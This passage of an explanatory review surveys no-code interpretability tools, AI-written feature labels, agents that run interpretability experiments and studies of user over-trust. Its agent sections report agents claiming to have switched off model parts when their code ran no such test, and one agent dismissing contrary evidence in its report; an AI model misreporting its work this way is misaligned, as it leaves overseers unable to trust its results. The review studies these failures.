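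Qwen also labels the features on the circuit page, so an explanation can repeat a wrong label and still pass the check. For example, the checker confirmed that layer 4 had a feature for "country capitals" by finding the label "Identifying country capitals", which Qwen had written earlier. Other claims passed because they fitted a "general principle" that early layers deal with grammar, but such claims would pass for almost any prompt.

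The graph is also only an approximation of OLMo-2. It comes from a transcoder with just 512 features per layer, compared with the 2.5 million in the Gemma transcoders behind the Dallas example. Eidt and Feldhus tested the graph by switching off the features and paths it highlighted in the model, which changed the output much more than switching off random ones. This is good evidence that the highlighted features matter, but it doesn't test Qwen's explanations of what they mean.

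Eidt and Feldhus recognise the risk in having one model write and check the same text. They limit it with fixed rules and by leaving as much as possible to ordinary code. Using a different model for the remaining checks would help too, though it wouldn't catch errors in the analysis itself.

### Eighteen students near the top of the scale

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of them with little or moderate experience of language models. The students spent about an hour with it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right on average, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA lowered barriers to understanding across experience levels.

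The scores are too close to the maximum to support this. Novices missed about half a question out of nine on average, so experts could hardly have done better. Harder questions might have shown a large gap between the two groups.

The correlation of 0.30 between experience and understanding is also inconclusive. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

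The students took no test beforehand, and no group used the charts without the explanations, so even a harder quiz wouldn't have shown that the explanations closed a gap between students. That gap may have been small from the start, because all of them studied computer science. Many also relied on the study's facilitator for context.

A written explanation apparently doesn't make up for a confusing chart. The students found the attribution heatmap the hardest display to use, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, even though it had an explanation right beside it. The main circuit graph overwhelmed many of them. They preferred displays they could explore, such as a 3D plot of the function vectors, which got a median of 5 for clarity.

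### How accurate are AI-written feature labels?

One sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is too many for people to label by hand on a site such as Neuronpedia. Models write the labels instead, and *DECODE* warns that they are prone to describing features unfaithfully.

Some labels are true but too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that shared only 235 labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Human experts wrote these labels, so the problem isn't limited to AI. The experts added notes to 70 features, and more than half the notes contained a hedge such as "mostly" or "sometimes". A site that shows only the label omits these qualifications.

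The top examples can also hide that a label is wrong. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responded at a strength of 33 to a sentence about a cat. Someone who had seen only sentences about pets would have labelled it "cats", but it also responded at 44 to "Copycat killer" and at 25 to "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters "cat".

A label about meaning should also hold when the same meaning is expressed in other words. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) sets out a test of this for Neuronpedia's labels. It checks whether features with topic labels respond to a paraphrase, and to the same sentence in Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the test can change the script and keep the words. A Neuronpedia visitor who speaks two languages can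 try a simple version in the text box on a feature's page.

Longer descriptions don't necessarily explain more. A natural language autoencoder turns a whole activation into fluent English. Like any autoencoder, it is trained to reproduce its input, so its descriptions need to contain enough information to identify the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that identifying an activation is not the same as explaining it. An explanation has to give the meaning of the internal state in a way that others can verify.

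One remedy is to test labels before anyone relies on them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes several competing explanations of a feature, then writes prompts to tell them apart. The visitor with "seven metres" and "seven o'clock" does this by hand.

### Explanation as a conversation

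ELIA gives every reader the same text, whatever they already know. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose what they call agentic interpretability, where the model under study acts more like a tutor and helps a person understand it. To do this, the model has to take the initiative, continue the conversation over many turns, and keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands.

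This fits the notebook workshop, where an unplanned discussion cleared up the students' confusion about next-token prediction. Kim and colleagues particularly worry about lay people, who they think could be shut out as models become more complex. They also imagine researchers changing a model's internal states while it describes the effects, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its descriptions consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

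Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples but no experiment. They acknowledge that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they prefer direct inspection where safety is at stake. The approach would also be hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change what the model says next. Two learners might learn quite different things, though a summary at the end would at least let them compare.

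The main caution for a newcomer is that a model's explanation of its own answer is also generated text. If the explanation is that the model answered "Paris" because it recognised the Eiffel Tower, patching can test that claim. How confident the explanation sounds is not a test of it.

### Agents that run the experiment

Other researchers use an agent to investigate a different model. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can often test a claim directly by changing the model.

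Developers have started building tools that let AI agents do interpretability work. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, based on several months of work with agents, introduces software that lets them work in Jupyter notebooks, along with a set of interpretability tasks to try it on. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes a code library that agents such as Claude Code are meant to use on their own, including for overnight experiments. *Mechanist* (2026) needs only a topic from the user. One agent turns each hypothesis into an experiment using a library of 32 methods, and another checks whether the conclusion holds when the method, data or model changes.

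With a tool like this, someone who can't program could have an agent run a study. Whether they should trust the results depends on how often agents are right.

### How often do their conclusions hold up?

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 very small transformers that do simple tasks such as counting and sorting. Other researchers had built these models from short programs, so the right answers were known. The agents were told which parts of each model mattered and had to work out what each part did. The paper's system, HyVE, makes an agent observe a part, guess its role and test the guess with an intervention, up to three times.

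The team also tried HyVE on a real model, Llama-3-8B, using ten parts involved in adding three numbers.

| Agent's model | Chose the right category for a part | Described the task correctly | Code ran without errors | Llama parts explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
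| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because there were only five categories, and an agent that always chose the most common one would have scored 44%.

Many of the coding errors would be familiar to a beginner, including wrong array shapes and miscounted token positions. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Gemini described the small models' tasks best but got seven of the ten Llama parts wrong, often because it trusted the logit lens more than the philosophers had and treated a reading as proof that a part caused the answer.

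Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it guessed from sample inputs and outputs without loading the model. A user who read only the final answers couldn't have told which ones were based on a causal test.

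An agent's explanation may also come from memory rather than from the experiment. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the parts of six published circuits, and its explanations came fairly close to the experts'. However, it could also reproduce the circuit for the John-and-Mary task from memory, including the number of each attention head. That task appears in the TransformerLens demo and in ARENA's exercises, so a student who repeats it with an agent may get the published answer regardless of what the experiment showed.

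Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory by mixing random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped a lot when the noise was heavy, so it wasn't working from memory alone. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls for each part, but it did not consistently do better than the same model reading a fixed set of results once. The experts' answers weren't always reliable. For example, one attention head known for attending to the previous token gave that token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

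Tan and colleagues gave ten agents a task much like a Neuronpedia visitor's, which was to find the best feature for a concept such as Portuguese. The agents wrote test sentences, saw which of 131,072 features responded in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, and submitted one. The overall score averages three measures: how prominent the feature is in texts about the concept, how well it separates them from similar texts, and how well it steers the model. The steering score is

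steering = 100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_unchanged, T_random)) / 4)

Each T is an AI judge's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the replies express the concept. The three ratings are for a model steered with the feature, the unchanged model and a model steered in a random direction. Subtracting the higher of the two control ratings keeps a feature from scoring well for an effect that steering in any direction would have.

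The best agent overall, which used Kimi K3, scored 65.8, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The best agents nearly matched the experts at separating texts (92.9 against 98.9) but were far behind at steering (31.5 against 57.8).

A careful reader could have caught some of the failures without knowing the field. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that responded more to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The feature had no steering effect. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded at 70 to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

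Agents based on generally stronger models tended to do better on this benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and more capable models have come out since, so error rates are likely to fall. But a better model doesn't guarantee an accurate report of what the agent did. Chenhao Tan's talk describes agents that reported switching off parts of a model when their code contained no such test. His group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to check whether a study followed its plan and whether its results can be reproduced and extend to new cases. He points out that researchers don't yet have good ways to evaluate agents like MechEvalAgent.

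### An expert with AI tools

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had studied neurons for years, published the most widely discussed AI-assisted result on 15 October 2026, in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped to popularise the view that single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but he now argued that most neurons have one main meaning.

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. After working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports an estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer model. That estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles".

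With 500 neurons, the margin of error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points. The definition of "one main job" matters much more. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and "one main job" may be an easier standard than the one Cammarata used in 2023.

His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as a neuron that responded to unrelated things. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw within seconds that they all contained a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

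AI tools are especially useful when the examples are hard to read. One neuron in a language model responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding and translating these, which few people could do without help, revealed "pr" there too.

But a language model can find a common theme in almost any list. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball makes up a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and warships, then explains that they all come from Italy. He uses the example to illustrate Cammarata's idea, but it also shows how easily someone could invent an explanation afterwards. One can test an explanation by using it to predict the neuron's response to something new, as with the dobermann and the snail for the V shape.

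Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since a harmless-looking neuron might contribute to something harmful in combination with others. That objection is serious for someone trying to rule out rare, dangerous behaviour, but matters less to a student who wants to know what a neuron usually does. Cammarata calls the language model results preliminary.

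The essay shows that AI tools can make an expert much faster. It provides little evidence about beginners, because Cammarata took the decisive step with the cat neuron by questioning an example that the field had accepted.

### Does someone with an agent still need an interface?

An agent removes several of the reasons for using a no-code interface. It can install missing packages, look up the name of a layer and write a sweep, and its user doesn't have to wait for a developer to add a new metric. The linguist who needs more than PatchLens offers can continue without learning Python first.

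Agents can also build interfaces. In March 2025, Lin reported that Claude Code had built a working steering app, "Steerify", from Neuronpedia's components with a single prompt and no fixes. Neuronpedia includes files that document its code for such agents. This was a demonstration by people who knew the code well, and an app that runs may still calculate the wrong thing. Even so, a teacher might soon be able to ask an agent for a page designed around one lesson.

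Someone still has to choose the question and recognise a wrong answer. The philosophers had the most trouble designing experiments. An agent can help by suggesting prompts and controls, but it can't decide what a philosopher means by a stereotype, or whether "steward" counts as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some agents only prompt a model and compare its answers, and that current tools for reading internal states haven't given agents clear gains. An agent asked about stereotypes might therefore never look inside the model, and the user would need to know enough to ask whether it had.

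Wrong answers are even harder to recognise for someone who can't read the code, because mistakes like the one caused by the Transformers update produce no error message. An interface's developers can test a patch once for everybody, while an agent may write new code for every request. Researchers can miss mistakes too, and Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research".

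An interface also shows people what they could ask for. The philosophers who asked for something like activation patching did so only after using the logit lens. Someone who starts with an empty chat box may not think to ask for patching.

None of these agent studies tested people who can't program. Khan and colleagues, Haklay and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all had the agents work alone, and Cammarata is an expert. So it is unclear how many of the errors a non-specialist would catch, though the Portuguese and clinical examples suggest that some can be caught just by looking carefully at the numbers.

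For now, it makes sense to use both. A student could ask an agent to run the landmark sweep, including the control patches whose scores are known in advance. The student can check those scores without reading code, then pick a few of the agent's other results and repeat them by dragging cells in PatchLens. This would catch many mistakes in the agent's own code, such as a patch at the wrong token. It wouldn't verify an average over 50 pairs, and if the agent also used NDIF's software, a bug there could affect both results.

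## Do easier tools lead people to trust results too much?

A PatchLens grid or a Neuronpedia feature page looks finished because the words are readable, the layout is tidy, and little in it looks like an estimate. People who never see the steps behind such a display may not think to question it. Clear displays can mislead. Lincroft and colleagues cite research finding that heatmaps meant to show which inputs a model relied on often looked similar whether or not the model had learned anything.

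Studies have found plenty of misplaced trust among users, but they don't show that easier tools make it worse, and one comparison suggests the opposite. Nearly all of this evidence comes from older methods that score a model's inputs, such as the words in a review or the columns of a table, so applying it to logit lens grids and patches is an inference.

### Data scientists and six planted problems

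In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a Jupyter notebook containing a dataset, a trained model and a tool that charts how much each input contributes to a prediction. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the notebook. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

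Only four of the 11 participants recognized the spike as a problem. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran several tests on the data, found that they agreed with the chart, and gave a confidence rating of 7 out of 7.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Their average confidence in understanding the charts was 5.6 out of 7. Well over half of the successes came from two questions with no hidden error, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. For the four problems hidden in the data itself, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts.

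In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with labels scrambled so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately explain what the score axis measured.

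The survey also compared two tools, InterpretML and SHAP. People read InterpretML's charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP's. When the labels were scrambled, InterpretML users trusted the model less than SHAP users did. The easier charts apparently helped people notice that something was wrong. However, each tool explained a different model, so the charts may not account for the whole difference.

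Defenders of no-code tools can fairly reply that experts with notebooks make the same mistakes. All 11 data scientists could have investigated the spike in code. But everyone in the study used a charting tool, so the study doesn't show how many problems they would have found in the raw data without one. Survey participants who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model, so experience seems to help and beginners may do worse. Kaur et al. (2024) report in a follow-up paper that several studies have found misuse and over-trust among lay users as well as practitioners.

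### Misreading highlighted words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether lay people can read a very simple display. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences each, with every word shaded red. Darker shading represented greater importance to a model judging whether the sentence was positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The researchers chose the shades at random, so participants could find the answer only from the colour.

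Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but people also rated words as more important if they were longer, up to about eight letters, or had strongly positive or negative meanings. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why punctuation would matter. Participants seem to have partly answered a different question, about which words they would have relied on themselves.

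Word length also skewed the ratings in a German version with 25 participants and in a study with 60 participants that used scores from a real model. These misreadings don't always show too much trust, since the worker with the full stop trusted the display too little. A PatchLens user who expects to see "Rome" might similarly give it more weight than the shading justifies.

### Top examples that suggest too narrow a meaning

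A display can also be accurate and still mislead. In the classic example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In text from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each list was correct, but someone who saw only one would probably have settled on too narrow a meaning for the neuron.

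The researchers also labelled lists of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but also in 82% of the lists for directions chosen at random. They found one in 14% of the lists of sentences drawn at random. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning, or even that it is more meaningful than a random direction.

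The problem still occurs, as the feature for the letters "cat" showed, although BERT is now an old model and its neurons differ from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Features can also fail to activate on text that their labels cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes how a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Top examples can't show these gaps because they include only passages where the feature was active.

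One remedy is to test the label on new text, as visitors can do on a Neuronpedia feature page. This works as a research method. The song interpretation of neuron 221 failed when Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the dataset, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes earlier work that generated new text from a label and checked whether the feature responded. But success depends on the choice of text. A visitor who believed the song interpretation and typed in more questions about songs would probably see it confirmed.

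### A patch that works by an unused route

Patching can mislead in a less obvious way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy only one direction of a state instead of the whole list of numbers. Researchers often find such a direction by training a search program to change the model's answer. The patch is

h′ = h_target + (p_source − p_target) · v

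Here v is the chosen direction, with length 1, and each p measures how far that prompt's state extends along it.

Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers. The first differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second is the same for both prompts, but changing it would change the answer. If the source state is (4, 0) and the target state is (0, 0), a patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the target state to (2, 2). The second number is now 2, a value it had in neither run, so the answer may change. If it does, a researcher would think they had found where the model keeps the relevant information, but the patch worked through a route that the model used on neither prompt.

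Copying the whole state would give (4, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. PatchLens always copies whole states, so a drag can't create this illusion. But Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that whole-state patching can miss an important part of a model because normally inactive backup parts take over its function.

Researchers have since disagreed about how often patches are misleading in practice. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push a model's states outside the range that ordinary text produces. This can be harmless or can activate hidden pathways in the model.

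In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether patches can succeed for the wrong reason by planting hidden routes in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. When they trained a search for a direction on a task about choosing "he" or "she", with the easier-to-detect kinds of route in place, between 81% and 100% of the successful patches got most of their effect from those routes.

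The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. A check for abnormal activity flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models. It flagged about 30% of the successes in one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the search away from the most likely directions. The check can miss a hidden route if each neuron involved stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule out hidden routes.

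A simpler safeguard is to compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that patching a learned direction often changes the answer more than copying the whole state that contains it. In one small Qwen model, on a film-review task, the direction moved the answer three times as far. They attribute most of this excess to training that rewards larger effects. The comparison would also reveal the problem in the two-number example, where copying the whole state does nothing.

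PatchLens users are fairly safe from this problem because they don't search for a direction. Neuronpedia users may be less safe, because someone who keeps raising a steering slider until the answer changes is also selecting for a large effect. As in the Dallas example, the changed answer is weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

### Do caveats beside the result help?

Lincroft and colleagues wanted PatchLens to explain each technique's limits next to its results. Kaur and colleagues' study supports this choice. They gave data scientists a printed tutorial that explained the scores, but most participants were still confused by the numbers on the charts and continued to rely on them. The researchers didn't test whether an explanation on the chart itself would have worked better. ELIA's claim checker similarly displays evidence beside each AI-written claim.

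Schuff and colleagues tested changes to a display. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, probably because every word then had the same amount of space for its score. Most of the other biases remained. Adjusting the colours to cancel out predicted misreadings stopped ratings from drifting over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

Studies of warnings about AI advice have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite an experiment in which a short text about AI performing worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, reminders to check the AI's answers reduced both over-reliance and the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. But Peters and Scharlau found that urging people to distrust a faulty image classifier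 didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, depending on how they express the uncertainty. Explanations, by contrast, increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions. These results favour caveats that tell people what to check over general warnings not to trust results. For example, PatchLens could show a note suggesting that users repeat the drag with another landmark. The evidence is indirect, because judging a chatbot's advice is a different task from interpreting a patch.

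### Does learning how chatbots work change how people use them?

A tool that teaches people how language models work might also make them better at judging a chatbot's answers. Puppart and Aru tested a very short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. They randomly assigned 19 to read a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next token, what its limits are and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The lesson took about 3.4 minutes longer to read than the introduction.

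The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to use it. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | With the lesson | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% | Not significant |
| Ignored right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% | Significant (p = 0.025) |

Students made the wrong choice on about 43% of the puzzles with the lesson and 38% without it, counting both kinds of mistake. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious in general but no better at spotting errors.

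The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With so few students, the 95% interval for the effect on following wrong advice runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson could have helped a lot. The measure of ignored advice is also flawed. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer could solve the puzzle themselves, but the researchers removed that answer from the options. A student who declined a correct answer just to work out the solution alone therefore counted as ignoring good advice, and couldn't select the right answer afterwards.

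*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

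| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The small difference for good prompts wasn't significant, so there was no clear sign of the general suspicion seen in Estonia. Workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they would have done worse than their classmates, the results make the workshop look better than it was.

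The two studies are compatible because their lessons and tasks differed. The French pupils had far more time and practised the skills they needed, while the Estonian students only read about them. The French pupils could also question a live chatbot, whereas the Estonians had only a screenshot. Both lessons combined an explanation of the mechanism with practical advice, so neither study shows what the explanation alone achieved. Practice seems the more likely reason for the French result, because the largest difference was in follow-up questions, which the pupils had practised in the workshop.

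A short lesson can also make people more selective about what they ask an AI tool. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, analysed a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults. People who saw a brief animation or set of images said they were less likely to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, but the lesson didn't change their intentions for lower-risk ones. The trial measured only stated intentions, and people may behave differently when they are worried about a symptom.

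According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people generally overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. PatchLens users may have overrated themselves slightly too. A tool could guard against this by having learners predict a patch's result before they see it, so they find out at once when they are wrong.
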